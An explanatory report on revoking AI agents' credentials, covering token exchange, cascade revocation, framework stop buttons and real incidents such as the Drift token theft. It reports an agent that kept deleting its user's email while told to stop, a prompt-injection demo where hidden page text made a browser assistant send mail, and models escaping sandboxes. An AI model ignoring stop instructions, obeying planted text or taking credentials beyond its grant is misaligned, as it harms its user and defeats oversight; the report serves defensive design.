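The calculation also works for an agent that holds a session cookie. If the shop looks up each session on its server, the cookie works like a reference token. Once Ruth ends the session, the agent's next click fails, unless the shop checks a cache or copy of the record that has not yet been updated.

A signed cookie that contains the session details works like a self-contained token. If the shop didn't check for ended sessions and the agent's cookie had six hours left, the agent could click 7,200 more times at 20 clicks a minute. If the shop checked a list of ended sessions and refreshed it every minute, the agent could click at most about 20 times, plus any clicks it made before Ruth's order reached the list.

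A list of revoked sessions can include only the agent's session. The other ways to reject signed cookies, setting a cutoff time or changing the signing key, would also log Ruth out on her phone and laptop.

Sites can combine the two designs by issuing a signed cookie that lasts five minutes and looking up the session record only when the browser needs a new cookie. This gives the same limit of 100 actions after revocation for an agent that takes 20 a minute. Short-lived access tokens and refresh tokens work together in the same way. Chrome's device-bound sessions also use short-lived cookies, so a site that supports them can end the agent's session by refusing to renew its cookie.

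An application's own session may outlast the user's session at the company's login provider, so Wes recommends asking the application's owner whether disabling a user's identity ends both sessions.

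## Exchanged tokens, sub-agents and work already started

By the time Ruth revokes her agent's access, the agent may have passed some of it on. Suppose she asked it to arrange a weekend in Lisbon. At 5:30 p.m. the agent got a token for a travel company and delegated the hotel booking to a sub-agent run by that company. At 5:40 the sub-agent exchanged that token for one of its own. At 5:50 it reserved a room and scheduled the payment for midnight. At 6:00 Ruth notices the strange messages and revokes her agent's access, but the sub-agent still has its token and the payment is still scheduled.

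### How one token becomes another

The agent's original token isn't valid at the travel company, so the agent has to exchange it. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues works like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ruth.
2. It can add an actor token, which represents the agent itself.
3. It can name the service where it wants to use the new token, and the scope it needs.
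4. The server validates the tokens and applies its own rules about who may act for whom.
5. If the rules allow the exchange, the server returns a new token. In the standard's examples, the new tokens last between a minute and an hour.

If the agent sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation, and the travel company sees only Ruth. If it sends both, the server can issue a token that names both of them. The contents might look like this:

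```
{
  "iss": "ruths-authorization-server",
  "aud": "travel-company",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-agent" },
  "scope": "booking:create",
  "exp": 1796495400
}
```

The first "sub" names the subject, Ruth, and "act" names the actor, her agent. The "aud" field (for audience) limits the token to the travel company, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 6:30 that evening.

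When the booking agent makes its own exchange, it becomes the current actor, and the server can keep Ruth's agent in the token as an earlier one:

```
"sub": "ruth",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-agent" }
}
```

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a stricter version of this format. Each actor's entry must also state which organization's naming system its name comes from, since two companies might both have a "booking-agent", and it should state whether the actor is a person, an ordinary service or an AI agent. If several agents share one client ID, each request should name the particular agent making it. A service could use tokens like these to tell Ruth's two copies of the same agent apart.

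The list of actors does not limit what each of them may do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a server can record every step of a delegation without narrowing the permissions at any of them. In Muruaga's model, software outside the language model calculates the scope of each agent p_i from the scope of the agent above it:

S(p_i) = S(p_{i−1}) ⊓ S_role(p_i)

The symbol ⊓ means the agent gets only the permissions found in both scopes and must follow the prohibitions in either one. For example, Ruth's agent may book travel and read her calendar, but the booking agent's role covers only travel. The booking agent therefore can't read the calendar.

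### Why the new token outlives the old one

Jones and colleagues write that a token exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". The old token normally stays valid after the exchange, and the new one can stay valid after someone revokes the old one. A server may pass revocations on to the new tokens, but their standard doesn't require this or define how to do it.

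In McGuinness's example, when Alice revokes her agent's access, tokens that other actors have already received remain valid until they expire. Once the authorization server knows about the revocation, it should refuse to issue new tokens for that combination of person and agent. McGuinness recommends short lifetimes for delegated tokens and, where users may withdraw consent at any time, a live check with the authorization server before sensitive operations.

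The travel company can't easily use the list of actors to close this gap. Under the exchange standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. Read literally, this rule prevents the company from refusing the booking agent's token on the grounds that Ruth's agent, an earlier actor listed in it, has lost its access. McGuinness allows local rules that consider earlier actors, but warns that they generally give less assurance.

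The table shows what Ruth has and hasn't stopped at six o'clock if the authorization server ends only the tokens it issued directly under her agent's grant.

| What exists at six | What happens to it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent's original tokens | They stop working, after any delay at the service | Ruth has already done it |
| Her agent's token for the travel company | It works until 6:30 | Revoking that token, if the company checks for revocations |
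| The booking agent's access token | It works until 6:40 | Revoking that token, with the same condition |
| A refresh token for the booking agent, if it has one | It can produce new access tokens after 6:40 | Revoking it at the server that issued it |
| The room reservation | It stays in place | Cancelling it with the hotel |
| The payment due at midnight | It goes through, unless the payment service checks the authorization again | Cancelling it at the payment service |

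The refresh token is the least likely item on this list. Jones and colleagues expect that servers typically won't issue one in an exchange, but allow it when the client needs access after the original credential has ended. That may suit an agent that works overnight, but it is also when Ruth's revocation achieves least. She may not find the booking agent on her connected-apps page, because she approved only her own agent.

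In the test for selective revocation, A must therefore include the credentials that sub-agents obtained through the agent. Ruth keeps her own login whether or not A includes them, so the difficulty is finding everything in A.

### Revoking an agent and everything below it

Cascade revocation ends a credential along with the tokens and sub-agents derived from it. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), an April draft from China Mobile, proposes a command for this. The caller names an agent rather than a token, and must supply a reason and a cascade depth. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 also revokes every agent below it.

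In the draft's example, an administrator revokes an agent that has behaved oddly, and the command also applies to three sub-agents. The reply lists all four agents, gives the number of revoked tokens (15) and includes a place to report failures. This is much more useful than the existing revocation call, which returns only an HTTP 200 status.

The command can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds, which would give Ruth time to find out what went wrong. Or it can remove only some scopes, so she could take away the agent's permission to send mail but still let it read mail.

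The draft is far from finished, though. Its security section contains only "TBD", even though anyone who misused this command could shut down a whole group of agents at once. The draft also doesn't explain how the server determines which agents are below which, or how the command reaches a server at another company. If the travel company issued the booking agent's token from its own server, Ruth's server might have no record of it. Chen and Su submitted the draft as individuals, and that version expired on October 29, 2026.

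Another approach doesn't need a complete list of sub-agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which a sub-agent can use only while the agent above it keeps proving that it is live. If revoking Ruth's agent also invalidated its proofs, the booking agent would lose access within a known time. But a network failure on Ruth's side could presumably stop the booking agent halfway through a legitimate booking.

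*Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers letting services restrict what an agent's sub-agents may do when something goes wrong with the agent, even before anyone has revoked a credential.

### Tokens that an agent narrows by itself

With some tokens, an agent can create a narrower copy without asking a server. The best-known design is the macaroon, which dates from 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The server starts with a key k and an identifier for the token, and calculates a code:

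s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

To add a restriction, the agent uses the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction)

It then passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The booking agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the first one because it can't calculate s₀ from s₁. A service that knows k repeats the calculation and checks that the last code matches. This way, Ruth's agent could turn a token for booking travel into one for a single hotel in Lisbon at no more than €300. Biscuits, a later design, use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without knowing a secret that would let it create new ones.

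Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that already uses macaroons for agents. Macaroons work well for limiting what a sub-agent may do, but they are harder to revoke than tokens from an exchange because the issuing server has no record of the narrower copy. The server can refuse the identifier that all the copies share, but that also ends the original and every other copy. A Biscuit has a separate identifier for each added restriction, so a service can refuse only the booking agent's copy. But someone has to know that identifier and send it to every service that might accept the token.

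*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes revocation as "extremely hard or even impossible" where services check tokens entirely offline. In its example, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. The user can revoke the coordinator's token as an emergency stop. When the flight agent next tries to book, the booking service follows the chain of delegation back to the coordinator, finds the revocation and refuses the booking.

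That emergency stop works only if the service looks up revocations, which reduces the benefit of narrowing tokens offline. The paper accepts the extra delay because network access is now nearly universal. *AGENTCAP* (2026) makes the same trade-off by having a service check every delegation in the chain each time an agent uses the token, without relying on saved results. Ruth could then revoke any one delegation and stop everything that depended on it, but a long chain would need several checks for every request.

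### A sub-agent with two customers

A cascade can also shut down too much. Suppose Ruth's brother Sam has an agent that uses the same booking agent. If Ruth's revocation shuts down everything below her agent, the booking agent stops working for Sam too, though he approved it separately.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access in such a case. They draw the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each person or agent to the agents they have authorized. Let reach(G) be all the agents that someone can get to by following arrows from a person or other trusted starting point. If Ruth withdraws one delegation e, the agents that should lose access are:

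T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had access before e was removed and can't be reached afterwards. When Ruth removes the arrow to her own agent, that agent is in T, but the booking agent isn't, because it can still be reached through Sam's agent.

A cascade that covers only one company's records will also miss a payment agent at another company, even if that agent's only authorization came through Ruth.

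Liu and colleagues tested these rules on workflows built with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They ran 25 setups 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least two agents had authorized the same sub-agent, and in 8 the sharing crossed company boundaries. The main results were as follows:

| Rule | 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid authorization | All 1,960 withdrawals |
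|---|---|---|
| Revoke everything below | Kept the shared agent in none | Correct in 35.7% |
| Revoke everything below, within one company | No separate figure | Correct in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary |
| VERA | Kept the shared agent in all 320 | Correct in all |

VERA scored perfectly because the tests counted its answer as the correct one. The failures of the simpler rules are more informative, but Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often real agents share sub-agents.

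When several users withdraw authorization at the same time, the server has to remove all of their arrows before it calculates which agents are still authorized. Suppose Ruth and Sam both cut off their agents during the same security scare. If the server checks Ruth's withdrawal alone, Sam still authorizes the booking agent, and if it checks Sam's alone, Ruth still does, so the agent keeps its access though nobody authorizes it any more. In random graphs with shared agents, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

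VERA assumes that any one valid authorization is enough. If a joint account required both Ruth and Sam to approve a payment, Ruth's withdrawal alone should stop it, and the server would need a different rule. VERA also doesn't cover how revocations reach the services, so the exposure window still applies. Even when the booking agent rightly stays active for Sam, someone has to decide what happens to the payment it has already prepared for Ruth.

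### A cut, and a barrier at every service

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, deals with cases much like Ruth's payment. In its opening example, a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees that the agent's process has ended. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker elsewhere can still act on it.

Cancelling is weak evidence because it is usually only a request. Zhu and Wang note that both MCP and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, let a service acknowledge a cancellation without guaranteeing that all the work has stopped. Their own protocol goes further:

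1. A central ledger records the cut, the moment when Ruth's authorization ends. Nobody can issue or extend access under it afterward. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages still on their way between them.
2. Each service learns of the cut and sets up a barrier. From then on, it refuses any action that relies on the old authorization.
3. Each service looks for anything that could still act later, such as tokens, queued messages, timers and reservations. It closes each item or moves it to another valid authorization.
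4. The services account for every message between them. The receiving service must have accepted or refused each one, or let it expire.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The fourth step catches an error that separate checks would miss. The travel company might report an empty outbox just before it sends a payment request, and the payment service might report an empty inbox just before the request arrives. Both reports would be true, but the payment could still go through.

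The order of events matters more than clock times, since clocks at different companies may disagree. Let c be the cut, b_p the barrier at service p, and k any action under the old authorization that the service accepted around the time of the cut or later. The protocol requires

c ≺ b_p and k ≺ b_p

where ≺ means "comes before". An action can therefore fall between the cut and the barrier and still go ahead, but the service has to issue a receipt for it. After the barrier, it can accept none.

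Whether the barrier stops Ruth's payment depends on when the payment service makes its last check. If the service checks the authorization again at midnight, a barrier set up at 6:05 will stop the payment. If it made its final decision at 5:50, when it accepted the payment into the queue, Zhu and Wang count the payment as already committed, and it goes through at midnight despite the barrier.

The protocol also protects Sam. The booking agent can continue work under his authorization only if that authorization is current and sufficient for exactly the same operation. The switch has to happen in one step, so that nobody can keep using Ruth's authorization under Sam's name. Sam never approved Ruth's hotel, so the booking agent can continue with his trip but not hers.

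The verifier can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent.** Every service has its barrier, and nothing can still act under the old authorization.
- **Not quiescent.** The verifier has found something that can still act, such as an open task or a message on its way.
- **Indeterminate.** Evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service doesn't answer.

A missing reply from a service never counts as success, however long the verifier waits. This standard is stricter than a "disconnected" message on an account page, and more honest with Ruth, who would know which services she still had to check.

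### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang compared cancelling, cutting, and cutting with a barrier. In each case, a separate process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | The scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Went through both times |
| Made the cut, without a barrier | 1 | Went through |
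| Made the cut and set up a barrier | 2 | Failed both times |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Failed |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old records | 1 | Failed |

These seven cases come from a set of 17. The others covered problems such as missing reports, messages in transit and attempts to reuse a finished certificate. All 17 gave the results that Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. In the first three cases in the table, the specified result was for the action to go through, so the protocol didn't stop an action in every case.

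A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded evidence in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

The tests support the claim that the barrier makes the difference, because the scheduled action was the same each time. But each "action" was only a harmless entry in a local file, and Zhu and Wang didn't test any real mail, travel or payment service. Their proof that a "quiescent" verdict is always right also rests on demanding assumptions:

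- All new access under the authorization goes through the ledger.
- The list of services is complete.
- Every service enforces its barrier at the last check before an action, and can list what it accepted earlier.
- Each message between services has a unique identifier and a recorded outcome.
- Nobody can forge the records, and they survive crashes.

Ruth's mail provider, the travel company and the payment service would all have to take part. If the travel company couldn't list its pending work or block it, the best available verdict would be "indeterminate". The proof that the process eventually finishes also requires other conditions, including that every service eventually responds.

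### Stop buttons in agent frameworks

Ruth may press "stop" in the agent's own app before she thinks of revoking anything. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured what such controls do in six frameworks for building agents. Khan wrote small test programs that didn't use a language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program recorded when an action took effect and whether the framework had already reported a pause, cancellation or timeout.

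| Framework | Did another action run during an approval pause? | Did an action land after cancellation? | Did an action land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | No; it refuses to set its own timeout on such a tool |
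| CrewAI | It has no approval step before actions | Yes, with a blocking tool | The action landed past the deadline, before the framework reported the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes, even with a non-blocking tool | Yes |

A blocking tool occupies its thread until it finishes, so the framework can report that it has cancelled the run while the tool keeps running. The three Python frameworks that Khan tested with non-blocking tools cancelled cleanly. Ruth cannot tell which type her agent uses.

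When an agent plans several actions for the same step and one needs approval, the framework pauses that one and lets the others run. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. Someone who clicks "reject" may therefore find that a related action has already happened.

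Khan also had language models drive the unmodified frameworks, and actions leaked past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In a separate test, GPT-4o planned actions in this way in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, on tasks Khan had written to make such plans possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise, though text planted by an attacker could trigger it reliably. The cancellation failures have more support from everyday use, because Khan found public bug reports describing them.

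Moving to sturdier software helps only partly. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that lets long-running programs survive crashes. Unlike LangGraph, Temporal didn't repeat completed actions after a restart, but an action could still take effect during an approval pause or after a cancellation. Temporal's documentation explains how cancellation works and doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others.

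Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a rejection or cancellation. It blocked every failure Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each change in the customer-service tasks. Like Zhu and Wang's barriers, it works only if no action can go around it. An intermediary that already makes all the agent's requests would be a natural place for it.

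Ruth should still press "stop", since it may prevent the agent from starting anything new. But she shouldn't take the app's confirmation as proof that the last action failed, and she should revoke the agent's access as well.

### What revocation can't undo

If the booking agent had paid at once, revoking its token at six would not return the money. Zhu and Wang say that even their strongest verdict doesn't reverse actions that a service accepted before its barrier, erase information an agent has already seen, or undo physical consequences. Ruth's colleagues have read the strange messages, and the booking agent may have kept her travel dates.

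Some actions can be reversed, but someone has to take a separate step to do it. The hotel may allow free cancellation, and the payment service may offer refunds. Ruth has to arrange these herself because her agent can no longer act for her. She should revoke its access before she cancels the room, or it might book another. The booking agent's token works until 6:40, so she should check for new reservations after that, and again later if the booking agent might have a refresh token.

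A limit set in advance can reduce what Ruth has to repair. Muruaga's model includes a cap on irreversible actions that agents can't raise and that can only shrink as they delegate work. If Ruth had allowed one payment for the trip, the booking agent could have paid for the hotel but not for a second hotel, however late her revocation arrived.

Delaying irreversible actions also helps, provided the user can see and cancel them. The hotel payment stays in the queue even after the token that authorized it stops working, but the queue also gives Ruth six hours to cancel the payment before any money moves.

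## What was revoked in real incidents, and who lost access

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare with Ruth's invented one. In two of them, thieves stole OAuth tokens from a company that made an AI product. In the third, an agent deleted its own user's mail. The same questions apply to each: which credential was used to do the damage, who revoked what and how quickly, who else lost access, and what still worked afterwards.

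### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, an attack using stolen tokens affected more than 700 organizations, according to SC Media.

According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders got into the company's GitHub account between March and June, then into the cloud servers that ran Drift, where they obtained the customers' tokens. Salesforce accepted the tokens as Drift's, so the intruders didn't need to find a flaw in it.

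Most of the dates below come from Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8 | The thieves begin copying data from Salesforce |
| August 9 | They read mail in a few Google accounts, using tokens for a related product, Drift Email |
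| August 17 | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the mail tokens and revokes them |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift returns, with some of its connections still missing |

The thieves first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12. They spent several days exploring it, then exported the support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later. A revoked token may keep working for minutes or an hour, but that delay made no difference to Cloudflare because the thieves had already finished. Faster revocation would have helped only if someone had noticed the theft sooner.

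Limiting the internet addresses from which Drift's tokens could be used might have stopped the attack altogether. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. Cloudflare recommends enforcing such restrictions in advance. A service that did so would have refused the stolen tokens unless the thieves had also sent their requests through Drift's own servers.

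The revocation on August 20 cut off one application, Drift, at many companies. Staff could still log in to Salesforce with their own accounts, and an administrator could restore Drift by disconnecting it, logging in and approving it again. But Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice that day didn't mention that attackers had already stolen tokens. An administrator could reasonably have taken the revocation for a precaution and reconnected Drift without ever checking for stolen data.

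Customers who reconnected in August may have given new tokens to a system that wasn't yet secure. Salesloft saw no sign of continuing misuse that month, but Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5.

### What the first revocation missed

The order covered Drift's connections to Salesforce, but the thieves had other credentials, including mail tokens they had used on August 9, 19 days before Google revoked them. Larsen and colleagues found that these tokens could open only the mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift. Google revoked the tokens and disabled Drift's connection to its business accounts. Neither step required mailbox owners to change their passwords.

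CyberScoop reported that Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. A customer who missed the notice could have left a stolen key working long after Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens.

The disruption also spread to people whose credentials were not known to have been misused. Salesforce first disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, Salesforce's marketing software, and then cut off Salesloft's main sales product, which runs separately from Drift. Users of that product could still send email and make calls, but their records no longer synchronized with Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Mandiant later found evidence of only limited reconnaissance in the main product, so the wider cutoff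 seems to have been unnecessary, though Salesforce had to decide before those findings were available.

Taking Drift offline affected everyone who used it, and the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites for 11 days. Salesloft used the time to replace OAuth tokens, application secrets and its employees' passwords, and to shorten sessions on its internal systems.

Cloudflare went further than Salesloft had asked. By August 25, it had disabled Drift's user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions. It also disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce, then restored them one at a time with new secrets. This was disruptive, but it dealt with the possibility that the thieves had compromised another application.

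None of these steps could recover the stolen data, which contained more credentials because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. The thieves searched it for passwords and cloud-service keys. Cloudflare searched the same data, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them.

### Tokens that outlived the product

The 2026 case began with an office suite from Context, a small AI company. The suite's agents could work in a user's other applications, and the product had already shut down by the time its users learned of the danger. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context, but its Google settings apparently let the employee approve this access.

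Trend Micro traces the attack to malware that infected Context in about February 2026. In March, Context found an intruder in its cloud servers. It hired investigators, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the servers and the product. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

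Closing the servers would have stopped Context's agents, but it didn't revoke their tokens, which can outlast the application. Users could have removed the application from their Google accounts in March if anyone had warned them. They might also forget a discontinued product and not check whether it still has access to their accounts.

Vercel (2026) describes what the intruder did next:

1. The intruder used access gained through Context to take over the employee's Google account.
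2. That account provided a way into the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems.
4. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep API keys and database passwords. The intruder decrypted the ones that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

Vercel doesn't explain how the intruder went from access through an application to control of the employee's whole account. Mail permissions may have helped with the second step, through an emailed login or password-reset link. In the test for selective revocation, A contained far more than the token the employee had approved. Once the intruder controlled the account, revoking the token alone would not have been enough.

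Neither company's statement shows when anyone revoked the token. Vercel published the application's client ID and urged Google administrators and account owners to check for it. Searching for the ID is more reliable than searching for a product name, especially after the product has closed.

Vercel's customers had to replace every exposed secret at the service that had issued it, then update the programs that used it. Vercel warned that deleting a project, or even a whole Vercel account, wouldn't solve the problem, because a copied database password would still open the database. Vercel found more affected accounts after the first round of warnings. It declared its own remediation complete on October 16, 180 days after it disclosed the incident.

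### An agent that didn't stop

In a case that involved no theft, Summer Yue's own agent, OpenClaw, kept deleting her email from at least 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. while she told it to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, although an AI system wrote the summary in that record.

Yue ended the deletions by killing the processes on her computer. She doesn't mention revoking a credential. The screenshot that Willison reproduced shows "gog gmail" commands, which come from a command-line tool that normally connects to Google through OAuth. If she had set it up that way, she could have removed the tool's access from her Google account page on her phone, and her own login would have kept working.

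It is hard to say whether revoking the agent's access would have been quicker, because she would have had to find the right entry, perhaps under a name she didn't recognize, while the agent kept deleting. Killing the processes was a sensible first move since she could reach the computer, but anyone in her position should revoke the access afterwards.

IBTimes UK reports that the agent later admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do it again. That promise did not protect her, because the agent could lose her next instruction the same way it had lost the first. Yue had tried the arrangement on a small test inbox, where it worked well. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

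The damage may have been easier to repair than in the two thefts, because one of the agent's commands was meant to move old mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. Mail that the agent had only moved there could be restored.

### What the three cases have in common

| | Drift | Context and Vercel | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential misused | Stolen OAuth tokens | A stolen OAuth token, then the employee's accounts | The agent's own access to her mail |
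| What people ended | Drift's tokens, customers' API keys and, for 11 days, the product itself | Customers' exposed secrets; the statements don't cover the token | The agent's processes |
| Time from first misuse to the cut | 12 days for Salesforce, 19 for mail | Unknown | At least three minutes |
| Who else was affected | All Drift customers, and users of Salesloft's main product | Vercel customers, who had to replace secrets | Anyone using other programs on the computer |
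| What could still work | Credentials in the copied data | Copied secrets, until customers replaced them | Any credential saved on the disk |

In each case, the first revocation left something in place that could still do harm. The Drift case also shows that a vendor can revoke one application's tokens at hundreds of companies without logging out those companies' staff. It doesn't show how often such revocations go well, because those that work promptly and disrupt nobody rarely make the news.

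The cases provide even less evidence about how delegated access compares with a shared login. Both thefts involved OAuth tokens, and Yue's agent probably held one too. None of the three cases involved an agent working in its user's own browser session, so they don't show how much more trouble that would have caused. Some Salesloft employees got new passwords, but this was part of the response to a break-in, not a way to remove an agent.

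The thefts also differ from Ruth's problem because an intruder was acting, rather than a malfunctioning agent. A thief can copy a token to another machine and hide the evidence. The intruder at Cloudflare tried to hide it by deleting the export job. A malfunctioning agent usually keeps working in the same place, where its user has a better chance of finding it. The long delays in the Drift case therefore don't predict how long Ruth would take to notice strange messages sent under her name.

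### How often agents cause incidents

Surveys cover more organizations, but their results depend heavily on what they count. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organizations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm EMA about agents acting outside their intended scope. That category is broader because it includes mistakes few companies would call a security incident, such as filing a document in the wrong folder.

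Three companies that sell identity or access products have also published figures: Teleport in *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), Akeyless in *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026), and FusionAuth in a survey summarized in *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Livingston | An agent led to a security incident | 41% |
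| EMA | Agents acted beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Teleport | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35% |
| Teleport | A suspected AI-related incident | 24% |
| FusionAuth | A confirmed identity-related AI incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
| Akeyless | Agents accessed data they shouldn't have | 45% |

Akeyless surveyed 400 security and IT leaders. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, far less than the gap between Teleport's 35% and FusionAuth's 65% for confirmed incidents. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably explain most of that gap. All three vendors also benefit if companies worry about agents' access.

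FusionAuth found that the organizations that felt best prepared had the most incidents, and called this counterintuitive. The reason may be that companies that keep good records of their agents' actions find incidents that others miss, and also feel better prepared.

These figures suggest that agent incidents aren't rare, but they don't help Ruth estimate her own risk. They cover organizations, many of which may run dozens of agents, and each organization is counted once however many incidents it had. The figures also don't show how many incidents ended with a revocation, or whether anyone was locked out.

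### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

Revoking an agent's own token doesn't contain the agent if it can get another credential. Suppose Ruth's agent runs on her laptop, where she keeps her shop password in a text file. She removes the agent's access to her mail, and the authorization server revokes every token under that grant. The agent can still read the file and log in to the shop.

A sandbox can keep an agent away from such files as long as the agent stays inside it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

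A lower tendency may still leave some risk, and a small risk adds up over many jobs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent had a 1% chance in each job of taking a credential from outside its sandbox. Over 100 independent jobs, the probability of at least one such act would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent can also find credentials without leaving its sandbox. Anything with read-only access to Cloudflare's support cases could have read the 104 API tokens in them. Set A in the test for selective revocation must therefore include every working credential in the files, messages and records the agent can read. A narrow scope keeps A small only if the data within that scope contains no secrets.

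To contain such an agent, its user should first stop it and cut off its access to wherever she keeps credentials. She can then revoke the agent's own tokens and replace any other credentials it could have read. If she changed the shop password while the agent could still open the text file where she keeps it, the agent could read the new one.

Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to find those credentials by searching their Salesforce records for words such as "password", "secret" and "key", and for the characters that Amazon's cloud keys start with. Ruth could search her mailbox and documents in much the same way. Old messages may contain a password she once sent to a relative, or a recovery code she mailed to herself.

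Removing the agent's mail access doesn't disrupt Ruth, but if her own mail password is in that text file, she also has to change it on every device, because the agent has it too, even though she never meant to share it.

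## The argument for giving agents their own credentials, and the objections

Ruth's agent could have picked up her shop password by accident, from a text file. Many people give an agent the same access on purpose by letting it work in their own browser. The argument for giving it separate credentials runs as follows:

1. A user must be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation.
2. People hesitate to stop an agent if they lose their own access in the process.
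3. If the agent has its own credentials, they can stop it and keep their access.
4. So agents should have their own credentials.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that users can't count on an agent to disconnect itself when it is ignoring them or following someone else's instructions. Yue's agent kept deleting mail while she told it to stop. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or message contains text that the model takes for instructions. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, describes a demonstration in which a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page led the assistant to send the attacker mail from the user's Gmail account.

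But a password change also stops an agent without its cooperation, so the first premise gives no reason to prefer separate credentials, and the argument depends on the other two. It also needs an unlisted assumption, that separate credentials don't cause more trouble than they save. Most of the objections challenge that assumption.

### The OpenID Foundation's reasons

South reaches the same conclusion in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, mainly because of accountability. If the agent has been impersonating Ruth and one of her colleagues complains about a strange message, the mail provider can't tell from its logs whether Ruth or the agent sent it.

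South wants services to replace impersonation with explicit delegation, so that a gateway checking each request can record who gave the authority and which agent used it. For agents that work for one person, South describes a "sub-identity" derived from the user's session but distinct from it. A service using this design would have to decide whether the agent keeps working after the user logs out.

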